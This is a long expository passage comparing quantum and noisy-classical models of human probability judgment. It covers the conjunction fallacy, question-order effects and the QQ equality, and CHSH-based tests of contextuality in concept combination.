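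In a 2014 commentary on the paper by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, Hampton welcomed several of their ideas. He agreed that a concept takes a definite form only in some context. "Newspaper", for instance, can mean a physical object, a business or a building. People in his experiments also often said they had never considered whether something like rhubarb was a fruit. But he thought it unfair to say that no traditional theory satisfactorily explained combinations. His composite prototype model explained many of the same effects less quantitatively, which he considered appropriate for such imprecise measurements.

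Hampton pointed out that some of the mean weights came from only ten people. A weight of 0.5 from ten people has a standard error of about 0.16, yet Aerts gives interference angles to a ten-thousandth of a degree, which is more precision than the data support. For example, a pencil eraser has weights of 0.4 as an instrument, 0.7 as a tool and 0.45 as "instruments or tools", and Aerts calculates an angle of 103.6330°. If the weight for the disjunction had been 0.1 higher, it would have equaled the average of the other two, and the angle would have been 90°, which means no interference.

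Hampton also objected that the Brussels group treats typicality and membership as one variable. This criticism applies only partly to the mint model, because Aerts calculated membership weights from whether ratings were positive or negative and ignored their size. It applies fully to the model in which people choose good examples, because its estimates depend on how high the ratings were. Aerts and colleagues say they plan to collect the choices directly. They justify the estimates by the strong correlation between the two measures, but that correlation does not make the measures interchangeable.

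Hampton mainly recommended connecting the numbers in the quantum model to measurable features of the concepts, such as the properties people associate with them. He saw no conflict between the two approaches, since the mathematics might describe the same process at another level. The group's remarks about doubt suggest a test. If people tend to assign items they cannot classify to "fruits or vegetables", then separate participants' ratings of how hard each item is to classify should predict the interference. Without such a link, the angle only records how far a judgment was from the average.

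Aerts responds to demands for a better fit by saying that fitting data is a necessary test, but explanation is the main aim. The group's best quantitative argument is the experiment with negated concepts, in which the weights of four mutually exclusive conjunctions added up to 1.81 on average instead of 1. In the model, the logical sector gives a total of 1, and the emergent sector, which averages, gives 2. Without interference, the predicted total is therefore 1 + n², where n² is the weight of the emergent sector, so a total of 1.81 implies that n² is 0.81. The model correctly places the total between 1 and 2, but so would an ordinary mixture of averaging and the product rule, and n² could have been adjusted to match any total in that range.

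## Do errors in probability judgment favour quantum models over noisy classical ones?

Research on probability judgment tests quantum models more strictly than fitting them to the data on mint and mushrooms does, because quantum theory makes an exact prediction about these judgments with no adjustable parameters. Classical theories with random error also make exact predictions about them.

### Linda and the pollsters

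In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most ranked the statement that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement above the statement that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks the classical rule for conjunctions. This error, the conjunction fallacy, is the counterpart of overextension, except that people are judging probability instead of membership.

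The conjunction fallacy is real, but less common than the best-known figure suggests. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that more than 80% of people committed it in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests. Part of that figure probably comes from the wording. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When researchers listed that reading as a separate option, or had people place bets, the rate fell to between 10% and 50%. It was typically 20% to 40% when they asked how many women in a group of women like Linda would fit each description.

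Pollsters found that the order of two questions can change how people answer them. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first and half the Gore question. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the results for people who answered "yes" or "no" to each question.

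| Answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Clinton did about 5 percentage points better when his question came second, and Gore did about 9 points worse.

### How one answer changes the next

The quantum account explains both findings in the same way. Answering a question changes a person's state, which is represented by an arrow. The arrow turns to the direction of the answer given, and the person answers the next question from this new state. Pothos and Busemeyer, in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, call two questions incompatible if answering one leaves a person undecided about the other. For such questions, "A and B" can only be defined as a sequence, either "A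 and then B" or "B and then A".

A two-dimensional example shows how this produces the fallacy. Let the horizontal axis be "yes, a bank teller" and the vertical axis "no". Linda's description puts the state at (0.316, 0.949), so the probability of "bank teller" is 0.316², or 0.10. Let "yes, a feminist" be the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707). The state's projection onto it has length 0.894, so the probability of "feminist" is 0.894², or 0.80. After that answer, the state lies on the diagonal. This is halfway between the two bank teller axes, so the probability of "bank teller" is 0.50. "Feminist, then bank teller" therefore has a probability of 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, four times that of "bank teller" alone.

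In the reverse order, the probability is only 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. So the explanation depends on people considering feminism first, and its proponents assume that people start with the more probable part. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that the data should distinguish "bank teller and feminist" from "feminist and bank teller".

### The QQ equality

A quantum model with freely chosen angles could fit many order effects. But the probability of giving the same answer to both questions cannot depend on the order of the questions, whatever the angles and however many dimensions the space has. Wang and Busemeyer named this the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

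To derive it, let P project an arrow onto the "yes" region for question A, and let Q do the same for question B. Projecting twice onto the same region has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P and QQ = Q, but PQ and QP may differ. The projections onto "no" are 1 − P and 1 − Q.

If the state is s and A comes first, the probability of two "yes" answers is the squared length of QPs, which equals the inner product of s with PQPs. In the same way, (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) gives the probability of two "no" answers. Multiplying out and adding, we get

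PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

The right-hand side stays the same when P and Q change places, so the order of the questions does not affect the total. In the Linda example, the two matching pairs of answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 if feminism comes first, and 0.05 and 0.45 if it comes second. The total is 0.50 in either order.

In the Gallup poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers to the two questions when Clinton came first and 22.5% when Gore did. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and to two laboratory experiments. Four surveys were Gallup polls already known for their order effects. According to Inside Science, the other 66 were Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011. Wang and colleagues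 chose them without regard to their results. Across the Pew surveys, the order effects were statistically significant (p = 0.0004), while departures from the equality were not (p = 0.46).

The equality holds automatically when order has no effect, so most of these surveys barely test it. Only 17 of the 72 data sets had an order effect above 0.10, but in those 17 the departures from the equality stayed small even where the order effects were large. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a 2026 article, adds perception and memory tasks to the evidence and stresses that no parameter could be adjusted to improve a bad fit.

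One Gallup poll, which asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, clearly violated the equality. In one order, 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently, compared with 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that interviewers explained each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The derivation of the equality assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question, but here the new information changed it too. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015) object in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* that if the background information counts as part of each question, nothing comes between the two questions and the equality should hold.

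### A classical route to the same equality

Order effects are compatible with classical probability. In *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, Dzhafarov and Kon treat the answer to a question as a different variable depending on whether the question is asked first or second, the same method that gave mint a classical model. Wang and Busemeyer object that this merely redescribes the results and gives no reason to expect the QQ equality.

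A simple classical mechanism does give a reason to expect the equality. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) proves that if people sometimes just repeat their first answer, order effects appear and the equality still holds exactly. Suppose that 47% of people trust both Clinton and Gore, 5% trust only Clinton, 28% trust only Gore and 20% trust neither, and that a third of each group repeat their first answer. Of the 28% who trust only Gore, a third say "no" twice if Clinton comes first and "yes" twice if Gore does. The other two thirds answer the two questions differently in either order, as do two thirds of the 5% who trust only Clinton. The share of people who give two different answers is therefore two thirds of 33%, or 22%, in either order.

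These invented figures predict that 49% of respondents say "yes" to both questions when Clinton comes first and 56% when Gore comes first, as in the poll. All eight predicted shares are within 1.3 points of the real ones. We chose the figures to match the poll, but the equality would hold for any figures.

Repetition can't explain every order effect, because it always raises one "yes" rate and lowers the other by the same amount. In a 1996 Gallup poll about hostility between black and white Americans, each "yes" rate was 10 to 12 points higher when its question came second, and the equality still held. The quantum model fits both patterns. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, offer a classical alternative in which the first question primes the answer to the second, and report experiments that support its new predictions. The surveys are therefore good evidence for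 a regularity in people's answers, but weaker evidence that its source is quantum.

### Asking about Linda in both orders

The quantum explanation of Linda can be tested directly. Saying "yes" to feminism and then "yes" to bank teller is one way of saying "yes" to bank teller. If that sequence is more probable than a "yes" to bank teller asked outright, more people must call Linda a bank teller when they are asked about feminism first. In the example above, the share would rise from 10% to 50%.

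In *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) asked each of more than 1,100 students in France two separate yes-or-no questions about a story, in one of the two possible orders. The stories were Linda and three others known to produce the fallacy. The experiment had seven versions, which differed in payment and in whether students answered on paper or by computer.

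The simplest quantum models failed in all seven versions. When each answer is a single direction, as in the two-dimensional example, the chance of "bank teller" after "feminist" must equal the chance of "feminist" after "bank teller". Ordinary conditional probabilities need not be equal in this way, and the students' answers were not. The same researchers had already found in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) that most existing survey data rule out these models. Proponents of the quantum approach mostly regard them as toy models, and prefer models in which an answer is a plane or a larger region.

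Larger models must still produce an order effect and obey the QQ equality. In two of the seven versions, any order effect was smaller than the 10 percentage points that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues set as the minimum that matters. The equality failed in the unpaid version of Linda, where 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 35% did in the other. The figure for "bank teller" also did not rise in that version. It was 8% when the question came first and 7% when it came second. In the paid version it rose from 1% to 4%, which is the right direction, but the change was only from two students to six.

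Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that the quantum explanation fails in at least three versions out of seven. The evidence is slightly less clear than that. One version without an order effect concerned a man's age and heart attacks, but the same story did show an order effect when tested on paper. Also, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's participants, the students never ranked the statements, and giving a firm "yes" may affect a person more than making a silent estimate. But the quantum models apply the same rules to both tasks, and a larger shift in the paid version would not undo the failure in the unpaid one.

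Repeated questions pose a further difficulty for quantum models. In the two-dimensional example, someone who calls Linda a feminist and then answers the bank teller question has only a 50% chance of calling her a feminist when asked again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, expected people to repeat their answers to many questions, and showed that standard quantum models can't combine this with order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested 325 people on 12 sets of issues and reported support for the quantum prediction that an intervening question makes the original answer uncertain. Forgetting would also make people less consistent, so some inconsistency alone would not be distinctive evidence for quantum models.

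*Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports that Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov proved that more general quantum measurements can combine order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality. These measurements can also violate the equality, so *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) treats a violation as ruling out only models based on projection. Because the more general theory is compatible with either result, the surveys don't support it.

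### Probability theory plus noise

Fintan Costello, a computer scientist, and Paul Watts, a mathematical physicist, think that people follow classical probability but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates the probability of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Each day in memory carries a mark for whether it rained, and the person misreads a mark with probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, the average estimate is

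P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

When rain is rare, there are many more dry days to miscount as rainy than rainy days to miscount as dry, so the errors don't cancel out. With d = 0.25, the average estimate is 0.25 for an event that never happens and 0.75 for one that always happens.

"Rain and wind" has its own marks in memory, which the person misreads as often as the marks for rain or wind alone. Average estimates therefore still obey the conjunction rule, though individual estimates may break it. If the true probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", the average estimates are 0.275 and 0.27, and random scatter will often reverse their order. Reversals can happen at most half the time, so the model can't produce a rate of 80% unless memory is noisier for conjunctions. Costello and Watts attribute the excess to the wording of the Linda problem.

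The model's most precise predictions are about sums of judgments. Each judgment adds d to the sum if it has a plus sign and subtracts d if it has a minus sign. The bias cancels if there are equally many of each; otherwise, a fixed amount remains. Costello and Watts asked 68 students about the weather in Ireland, using nine pairs such as "cold" and "windy", and analyzed the answers of 66. Probability theory requires all the sums below to be 0.

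| Sum of estimates | Predicted average | Observed average, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A, and three similar sums | d | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B), and one similar sum | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

A noise rate of about 0.25 fits the whole table, although the students committed the conjunction fallacy in 46% of cases. Students with higher estimated noise also committed it more often. In an earlier experiment with 83 people, the sum in the top row averaged 0.7. Costello and Watts emphasize that the top two rows together average −0.01, but that average is close to 0 partly by luck, since the two sums missed 0 by about 4 points in opposite directions.

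They also argue that no rule of thumb could make the biases cancel unless it already contained the laws of probability. Simple averaging is a counterexample. Suppose people judge both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.3, both combinations get 0.55, and the sum in the top row is 1.1 − 1.1, or 0. "A and not B" gets the average of 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.75, so the sum in the third row is 0.55 + 0.75 − 0.8, or 0.5. Whatever the starting numbers, averaging gives 0 for the top two rows, 0.5 for the third and 1 for the last. People who average half the time and follow probability theory the other half would produce 0, 0.25 and 0.5, as in the table.

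Costello and Watts also object that averaging predicts a fallacy for almost every conjunction, while many conjunctions rarely produce one. This is a better argument against averaging than the sums are.

### A few samples and a cautious prior

The psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a related model in 2020, the Bayesian sampler. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out its mathematics. A person imagines or recalls N cases, of which x fit the description. Since a few cases are a poor guide, the person doesn't simply report x/N but combines the count with a prior expectation, whose strength is β. The estimate is

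(x + β) / (N + 2β).

With two cases and β = 1, the possible estimates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average estimate over many occasions is (1 − 2d)P + d, where d = β/(N + 2β). This is the noise model's formula, so the Bayesian sampler makes the same predictions for the sums in the table as long as N and β are constant. On its account, however, the bias is a sensible correction for having little evidence.

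In the Bayesian sampler, a person's estimates vary most from one occasion to the next for events with a probability near 0.5, and least for those near 0 or 1. In Costello and Watts's basic model, they vary by the same amount for all events.

### Comparing the two sides

The sums are a problem for the quantum explanation of Linda. If people always consider feminism first, the probabilities of "feminist and bank teller" and "feminist and not bank teller" in the example are 0.40 each, which add up to the 0.80 for "feminist". The two combinations that include "bank teller" add up to 0.50, far more than the 0.10 for "bank teller" alone. The model therefore predicts a bias only in the second sum, but in experiments both sums are biased by about the same amount. Costello and Watts show that this mismatch is general, and that the quantum model also wrongly predicts a bias in the sum in the top row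 of the table whenever order matters.

Their argument concerns a quantum model without noise. Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues have since proposed a hybrid, the quantum sequential sampler. In this model, a person forms a subjective probability by classical or quantum rules, and a random sampling process then turns it into a response. Such a model can produce both order effects and the biases that come from noise, so the sums don't rule it out.

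Quantum models have also been compared with a different kind of classical model, and have done well. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people made a choice and later rated their confidence. A quantum model fitted 7 of 9 participants better than a classical Markov model with the same number of parameters. But in that Markov model, making a choice has no effect on later confidence, so the result is stronger evidence that giving an answer changes beliefs than it is for quantum probability.

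Noise also has trouble explaining judgments about combined concepts. In the Brussels group's negation experiment, the weights for the four conjunctions added up to 1.81 on average. If d is the chance of a wrong answer about membership, the noise model predicts a total of 1 + 2d, so d would have to be about 0.4. Every weight would then lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, yet all the participants called an apple a fruit. The noise would have to be far greater for combinations than for single categories, and neither classical model explains why it should be.

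## What is contextuality, and how does it differ from ordinary sensitivity to context?

In every experiment described so far, people's answers depended on context, such as the other half of a phrase or the previous question in a poll. Nobody doubts that this context-sensitivity exists. Physicists use "contextuality" for a much stranger property of quantum systems, and some researchers argue that combined concepts have it too.

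### Three questions that always disagree

Suppose a pollster has three yes-or-no questions, X, Y and Z, but asks each person only two of them. Whichever two the pollster picks, everyone gives one "yes" and one "no". This is a poll version of the three-property puzzle from de Barros and Oas.

Suppose each person already had an answer to all three questions before the interview. At least two of the three answers must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. In any group of such people, the percentages whose answers differ on each pair therefore add up to at most 200%. This limit is one of Boole's conditions of possible experience. In the poll, the percentages add up to 300%.

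The poll therefore has no joint distribution, meaning that no assignment of probabilities to the eight possible sets of answers to X, Y and Z reproduces the results for all three pairs. Less extreme results can also lack a joint distribution. If 70% of people disagreed on each pair, the total would be 210%, which is also impossible.

Suppose the share of "yes" answers to each question is the same whichever question accompanies it. X and Z always get the opposite answer to Y, so they must have the same share of "yes" answers. They also always get opposite answers to each other, so their shares must add up to 100%. All three shares are therefore 50%. A pollster who looked only at the answers to one question would conclude that the accompanying question made no difference.

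### Two kinds of dependence

A set of answers is contextual if no single joint distribution fits the answers given in all contexts, after direct influences have been allowed for. A direct influence occurs when changing the second question changes the probabilities of the answers to the first. Physicists call this signalling, because a person who chose the second question could send a message to someone who saw only the answers to the first.

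Context-sensitivity is broader than contextuality and includes any dependence on surroundings. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2015), in *Context-Content Systems of Random Variables*, imagine asking people whether they like bees after a film about killer bees or after one about how honey bees communicate by dancing. If fewer people say "yes" after the killer bee film, the film has caused a difference that is visible in the share of "yes" answers. In the poll about X, Y and Z, no share changes, but the relations between the answers cannot all hold at once.

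The distinction matters because contextuality cannot occur if people have definite answers beforehand and the interview merely reveals them. Finding contextuality would therefore suggest that some answers do not exist until someone asks the question, as Aerts and colleagues believe is true of many opinions about nuclear energy.

The same poll results can also arise because people remember their first answer. If people toss a coin to answer the first question and then deliberately contradict themselves on the second, every pair of answers will disagree and every share will be 50%. Physicists can exclude such causes by measuring two particles so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time, but psychologists cannot separate two questions in one person's mind. Obeid, Bruza and colleagues (2022), in *An Extension of Combinatorial Contextuality for Cognitive Protocols*, warn that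 researchers cannot adequately establish contextuality when causal influences are present.

### The CHSH inequality

Most tests of concepts use four questions, following a design from physics. Two experimenters, called Alice and Bob, each receive one particle of a pair. Alice makes one of two measurements, A or A′, and Bob makes either B or B′. Each measurement has two possible outcomes, scored +1 and −1. Alice and Bob can combine their measurements in four ways.

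For each combination, we multiply the two scores. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. We then add the products for three of the combinations and subtract the fourth:

A′B′ + A′B + AB′ − AB.

If all four measurements had fixed outcomes, there would be sixteen cases. Reversing every score leaves the products unchanged, so we need to list only the eight cases in which A is +1.

| A′ | B | B′ | A′B′ + A′B + AB′ − AB |
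|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 |

The total is always 2 or −2, so its average over any mixture of cases lies between them. If E(A, B) is the average product of A and B, then

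−2 ≤ E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B) ≤ 2.

This is the CHSH inequality, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published it in 1969. The minus sign can go in front of any of the four averages, which gives four versions of the inequality. Together, the four versions are also sufficient for a joint distribution to exist, provided each measurement has the same share of +1 outcomes in both of its combinations.

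Without the assumption of fixed outcomes, the total could be as high as 4. Quantum theory allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments with particles have exceeded 2. In quantum theory, Bob's choice of measurement doesn't affect how often Alice gets each outcome, so direct influence cannot explain the excess.

### The Animal Acts

In 2011, Aerts and Sozzo applied this test to the sentence "The Animal Acts", where "acts" means making a sound. They gave 81 friends and colleagues a questionnaire with four sets of sentences and asked them to choose the best example in each set. One set contained "The Horse Growls", "The Horse Whinnies", "The Bear Growls" and "The Bear Whinnies".

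Each choice counts as an answer to two questions, one about the animal and one about the sound. A is "horse or bear?", A′ is "tiger or cat?", B is "growls or whinnies?" and B′ is "snorts or meows?". The first option in each question scores +1 and the second scores −1. The table shows how many people chose each sentence.

| Options | Product +1 | Product −1 | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear, growls or whinnies | Horse growls 4, bear whinnies 5 | Horse whinnies 51, bear growls 21 | −0.78 |
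| Tiger or cat, growls or whinnies | Tiger growls 63, cat whinnies 4 | Tiger whinnies 7, cat growls 7 | 0.65 |
| Horse or bear, snorts or meows | Horse snorts 48, bear meows 7 | Horse meows 2, bear snorts 24 | 0.36 |
| Tiger or cat, snorts or meows | Tiger snorts 12, cat meows 54 | Tiger meows 7, cat snorts 8 | 0.63 |

The CHSH total is 0.63 + 0.65 + 0.36 + 0.78, or 2.42, which is above the classical limit of 2. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) reports a p-value of 0.017 for the comparison with 2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

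The same people also chose between the animals and between the sounds separately. Aerts and Sozzo combined these separate choices into sentences, so that someone who had chosen "horse" and "growls" counted as choosing "The Horse Growls". The total was only 0.09. It could not have exceeded 2, because each person had given one fixed answer to each question. The contrast still shows that people's choices of sentences depended on how well the words went together. Aerts and Sozzo concluded that the concepts "Animal" and "Acts" are entangled, a term physicists use for two particles that cannot be fully described separately. They applied the term to the experimental result itself, regardless of the mathematics used to describe it.

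However, people can exceed 2 just by choosing sensible sentences. The most popular choices were "The Horse Whinnies", "The Tiger Growls", "The Horse Snorts" and "The Cat Meows". Someone who made all four choices would score −1 on the first and +1 on the others, and because the first score is subtracted, the total would be 4. That is the highest possible total, well above the quantum limit, and reaching it only requires knowing which animals make which sounds.

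### The growling bear and the growling tiger

The derivation of the limit assumes that each question has the same answer whichever question accompanies it. The data contradict this. People chose "growls" 31% of the time when the animals were a horse and a bear, but 86% of the time when they were a tiger and a cat. Horses whinny, so "whinnies" was an attractive option in the first set but a poor one in the second.

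The next table gives the shares for all four questions. The last column shows the change in the average score, which is twice the change in the share because scores run from −1 to +1.

| Answer | Share in one context | Share in the other | Shift in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 68% with growls or whinnies | 62% with snorts or meows | 0.12 |
| Tiger | 86% with growls or whinnies | 23% with snorts or meows | 1.26 |
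| Growls | 31% with horse or bear | 86% with tiger or cat | 1.11 |
| Snorts | 89% with horse or bear | 25% with tiger or cat | 1.28 |

These are direct influences, and they are very large. For example, 72 of 81 people chose "snorts" when the animals were a horse and a bear, but only 20 did when the animals were a tiger and a cat. The same people made both choices, so at least 52 of them changed their answer.

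The influences rule out a single joint distribution for the four questions, whatever the CHSH total is, because one event cannot have probabilities of both 0.31 and 0.86. In *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*, the mathematical psychologists Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012) argued that the CHSH test is informative only if the share of each answer is the same in both contexts. They call this condition marginal selectivity, and Aerts calls it the marginal law.

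### Contextuality-by-Default

The test would be useless for most psychological data if it required equal shares, because people's answers nearly always depend somewhat on what else they are asked. Dzhafarov and Kujala therefore developed Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that allows for this direct influence and tests whether it leaves anything unexplained.

The theory starts by treating the same property in different contexts as different variables, which is the relabeling that gave mint a classical model. "Growls" beside a horse and a bear is a different variable from "growls" beside a tiger and a cat, so the CHSH design has eight variables instead of four.

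Dzhafarov and Kujala point out that variables from different contexts have no observed joint distribution. If each person sees only one of the two films about bees, nobody gives an answer for both films, so the probability that someone likes bees after the first film and also after the second is undefined rather than zero. The joint probabilities could not all be zero, because they must add up to 1.

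Researchers can still ask what joint distributions are possible. The test has two steps:

1. For each question taken separately, find the lowest probability with which its answers in the two contexts could differ. For "growls or whinnies?" it is 45/81, or about 0.56, because 25 people chose "growls" in one context and 70 in the other.
2. Look for a joint distribution of all eight variables that matches the observed results in every context and reaches the lowest probability for all four questions at once.

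If such a distribution exists, the data are non-contextual, because the direct influences account for everything. Otherwise, answers must change between contexts more often than the shares require, and the data are contextual.

The test leads to a simple formula. Someone who gives the same answer to each question in both contexts has a CHSH total of 2 or −2. Changing one answer in one context reverses a single product, which raises the total by at most 2. Someone who changes k answers therefore has a total of at most 2 + 2k. Averaged over everyone, the limit is 2 plus twice the sum of the probabilities that each answer changes. If those probabilities are as low as possible, doubling them gives exactly the shifts in the average scores. Non-contextual data must therefore satisfy

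CHSH total ≤ 2 + the sum of the four shifts,

where the CHSH total is the highest of the values obtained by moving the minus sign or using three minus signs. Kujala and Dzhafarov also proved the converse, that any data within this limit are non-contextual. When there are no shifts, the formula becomes the ordinary CHSH inequality.

Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, applied the formula to The Animal Acts. The four shifts add up to 3.78 before rounding, so the limit is 5.78. The observed total of 2.42 is far below it, so the sentences people chose are consistent with classical probability and direct influence.

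A CHSH total can never exceed 4, so once the shifts add up to 2 or more, no pattern of choices can count as contextual. The shifts alone therefore kept the Animal Acts from revealing contextuality in this sense. A better experiment would need options whose popularity depends much less on what accompanies them. A raised limit can still be exceeded in some experiments. Dzhafarov and colleagues cite a physics experiment with five measurements that exceeded the corresponding limit even though its shares were not perfectly constant.

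The method can also misclassify direct influence as contextuality, because it detects direct influence only through changes in the share of each answer. If people choose an answer by tossing a coin and then contradict themselves, each answer's share stays at 50%, so their answers would count as contextual despite having an ordinary cause. A positive result in psychology would need further evidence that no such habit produced it.

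### Order effects

The same theory applies when researchers ask two questions in both orders. Each order is a context, and each question has its own shift. The data are non-contextual if the average product of the two answers differs between the orders by no more than the sum of the two shifts.

Dzhafarov and Kon note that order effects that obey the QQ equality are always non-contextual, however large they are. Under the equality, equally many people give matching answers in both orders, so the average products are the same and their difference is 0. The sum of the shifts cannot be less than 0, so the difference cannot exceed it.

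In the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, the average products differed by less than 0.01, while the shifts added up to about 0.30. Equal products are sufficient to rule out contextuality, but not necessary. In the poll about Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, the products were not equal, but the shifts were large enough to leave the result 0.42 below the limit for contextuality.

Dzhafarov and colleagues checked 73 pairs of questions, including those two. Six results were above the limit, but in five of them the data were statistically consistent with the QQ equality and so gave no evidence of contextuality. The sixth exceeded the limit by 0.06, and its departure from the equality had a p-value of 0.008. But with 73 tests, there is a 52% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.01 by luck.

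The QQ equality is the most precise prediction of the quantum models of judgment, but it implies that the answers lack contextuality, the property most closely associated with quantum physics. Dzhafarov and colleagues do not see this as a reason to abandon the models. They regard it as good news for psychology, because the absence of contextuality limits behavior and so makes predictions possible.

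### Is direct influence a defect or part of meaning?

Aerts (2013), in *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory*, agrees that the shares change but does not think this undermines the finding of entanglement. He replies that physicists worry about direct influence mainly because it seems to allow faster-than-light messages. This problem does not arise when a person chooses a sentence. The choice is a real change in the person's state of mind, and it takes time.

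He also argues that direct influence is a sign of more entanglement. When the shares stay constant, quantum theory can represent the two measurements as separate and place all the entanglement in the state of the particles. When the shares change, as in The Animal Acts, the measurements have to be entangled as well.

Aerts illustrates his view with two vessels that are connected by a tube and hold 20 liters of clear water in total. At each vessel, an experimenter can either siphon out the water and see whether more than 10 liters comes out, or take a spoonful and check that it is clear. If both experimenters use siphons, exactly one of them collects more than 10 liters. If only one uses a siphon, that person always collects more than 10 liters. The spoonfuls are always clear. The product of the two siphon results is therefore always −1, the other three products are always +1, and the CHSH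 total is 4.

For Aerts, the vessels form an undivided whole, much like two entangled particles. But the example also supports his critics, because the water's flow can be explained without quantum theory. Under Contextuality-by-Default, the vessels are likewise non-contextual. Each siphon yields more than 10 liters half the time when the other experimenter also siphons, and every time when the other uses a spoon, so its average score shifts from 0 to 1. The two shifts raise the limit for a non-contextual system to exactly 4, which the vessels do not exceed.

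In *Quantum entanglement in physical and cognitive systems* (2019), Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues compare the meaning that connects words with the connection between entangled particles. They say their critics wrongly imagine that one question influences another, separate question. In their view, a person who chooses "The Tiger Growls" acts on the whole sentence at once, so there is no reason to expect the choice of sound to be independent of the animals on offer.

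This is a plausible description of how people read the sentences, but it weakens the argument from the CHSH inequality. If choosing a sentence is a single act, "growls or whinnies?" is not the same question when paired with a horse as when paired with a tiger, and the limit of 2 applies only if it is. Without that assumption, the four sets of choices fit classical probability, just as the separate events for mint did. Dzhafarov and colleagues say they do not see how Aerts's theory, which allows for changing shares, justifies using the inequality.

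The dispute is partly about what "contextual" means. De Barros and Oas call a measurement contextual if no single variable can represent its outcomes under all conditions, a definition that includes direct influence. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* calls direct influence "Type I contextuality". Dzhafarov and colleagues accept that many people use the word this way but consider that sense trivial, because it is unsurprising that an answer depends on the previous question. The Animal Acts is clearly contextual by the broader definition, as is a poll in which one question affects the next. But The Animal Acts is not contextual by the stricter definition, and its total of 2.42 is not evidence that the choices require a non-classical theory of probability.

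## Have tests on people, texts and language models found contextuality?

The Animal Acts experiment could not have shown contextuality in the strict sense, because people's answers to each question changed too much with the question that accompanied it. Researchers have since tested for contextuality using ambiguous words, a fairy tale, menus, pictures, text collections and language models. Some of the results exceed the limit that accounts for direct influence, and researchers now disagree about what that means.

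### Ambiguous noun pairs

An "apple chip" could be a piece of dried fruit or a part of a computer. Bruza, Kitto and colleagues (2013), in *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations*, tested 24 such noun pairs on 65 students. Before each pair, the students saw two priming words, one to suggest a sense of each noun. For "apple chip", they saw "banana" or "computer" to prime "apple", and "potato" or "circuit" to prime "chip". They then interpreted the pair and chose from a list the sense they had given each noun.

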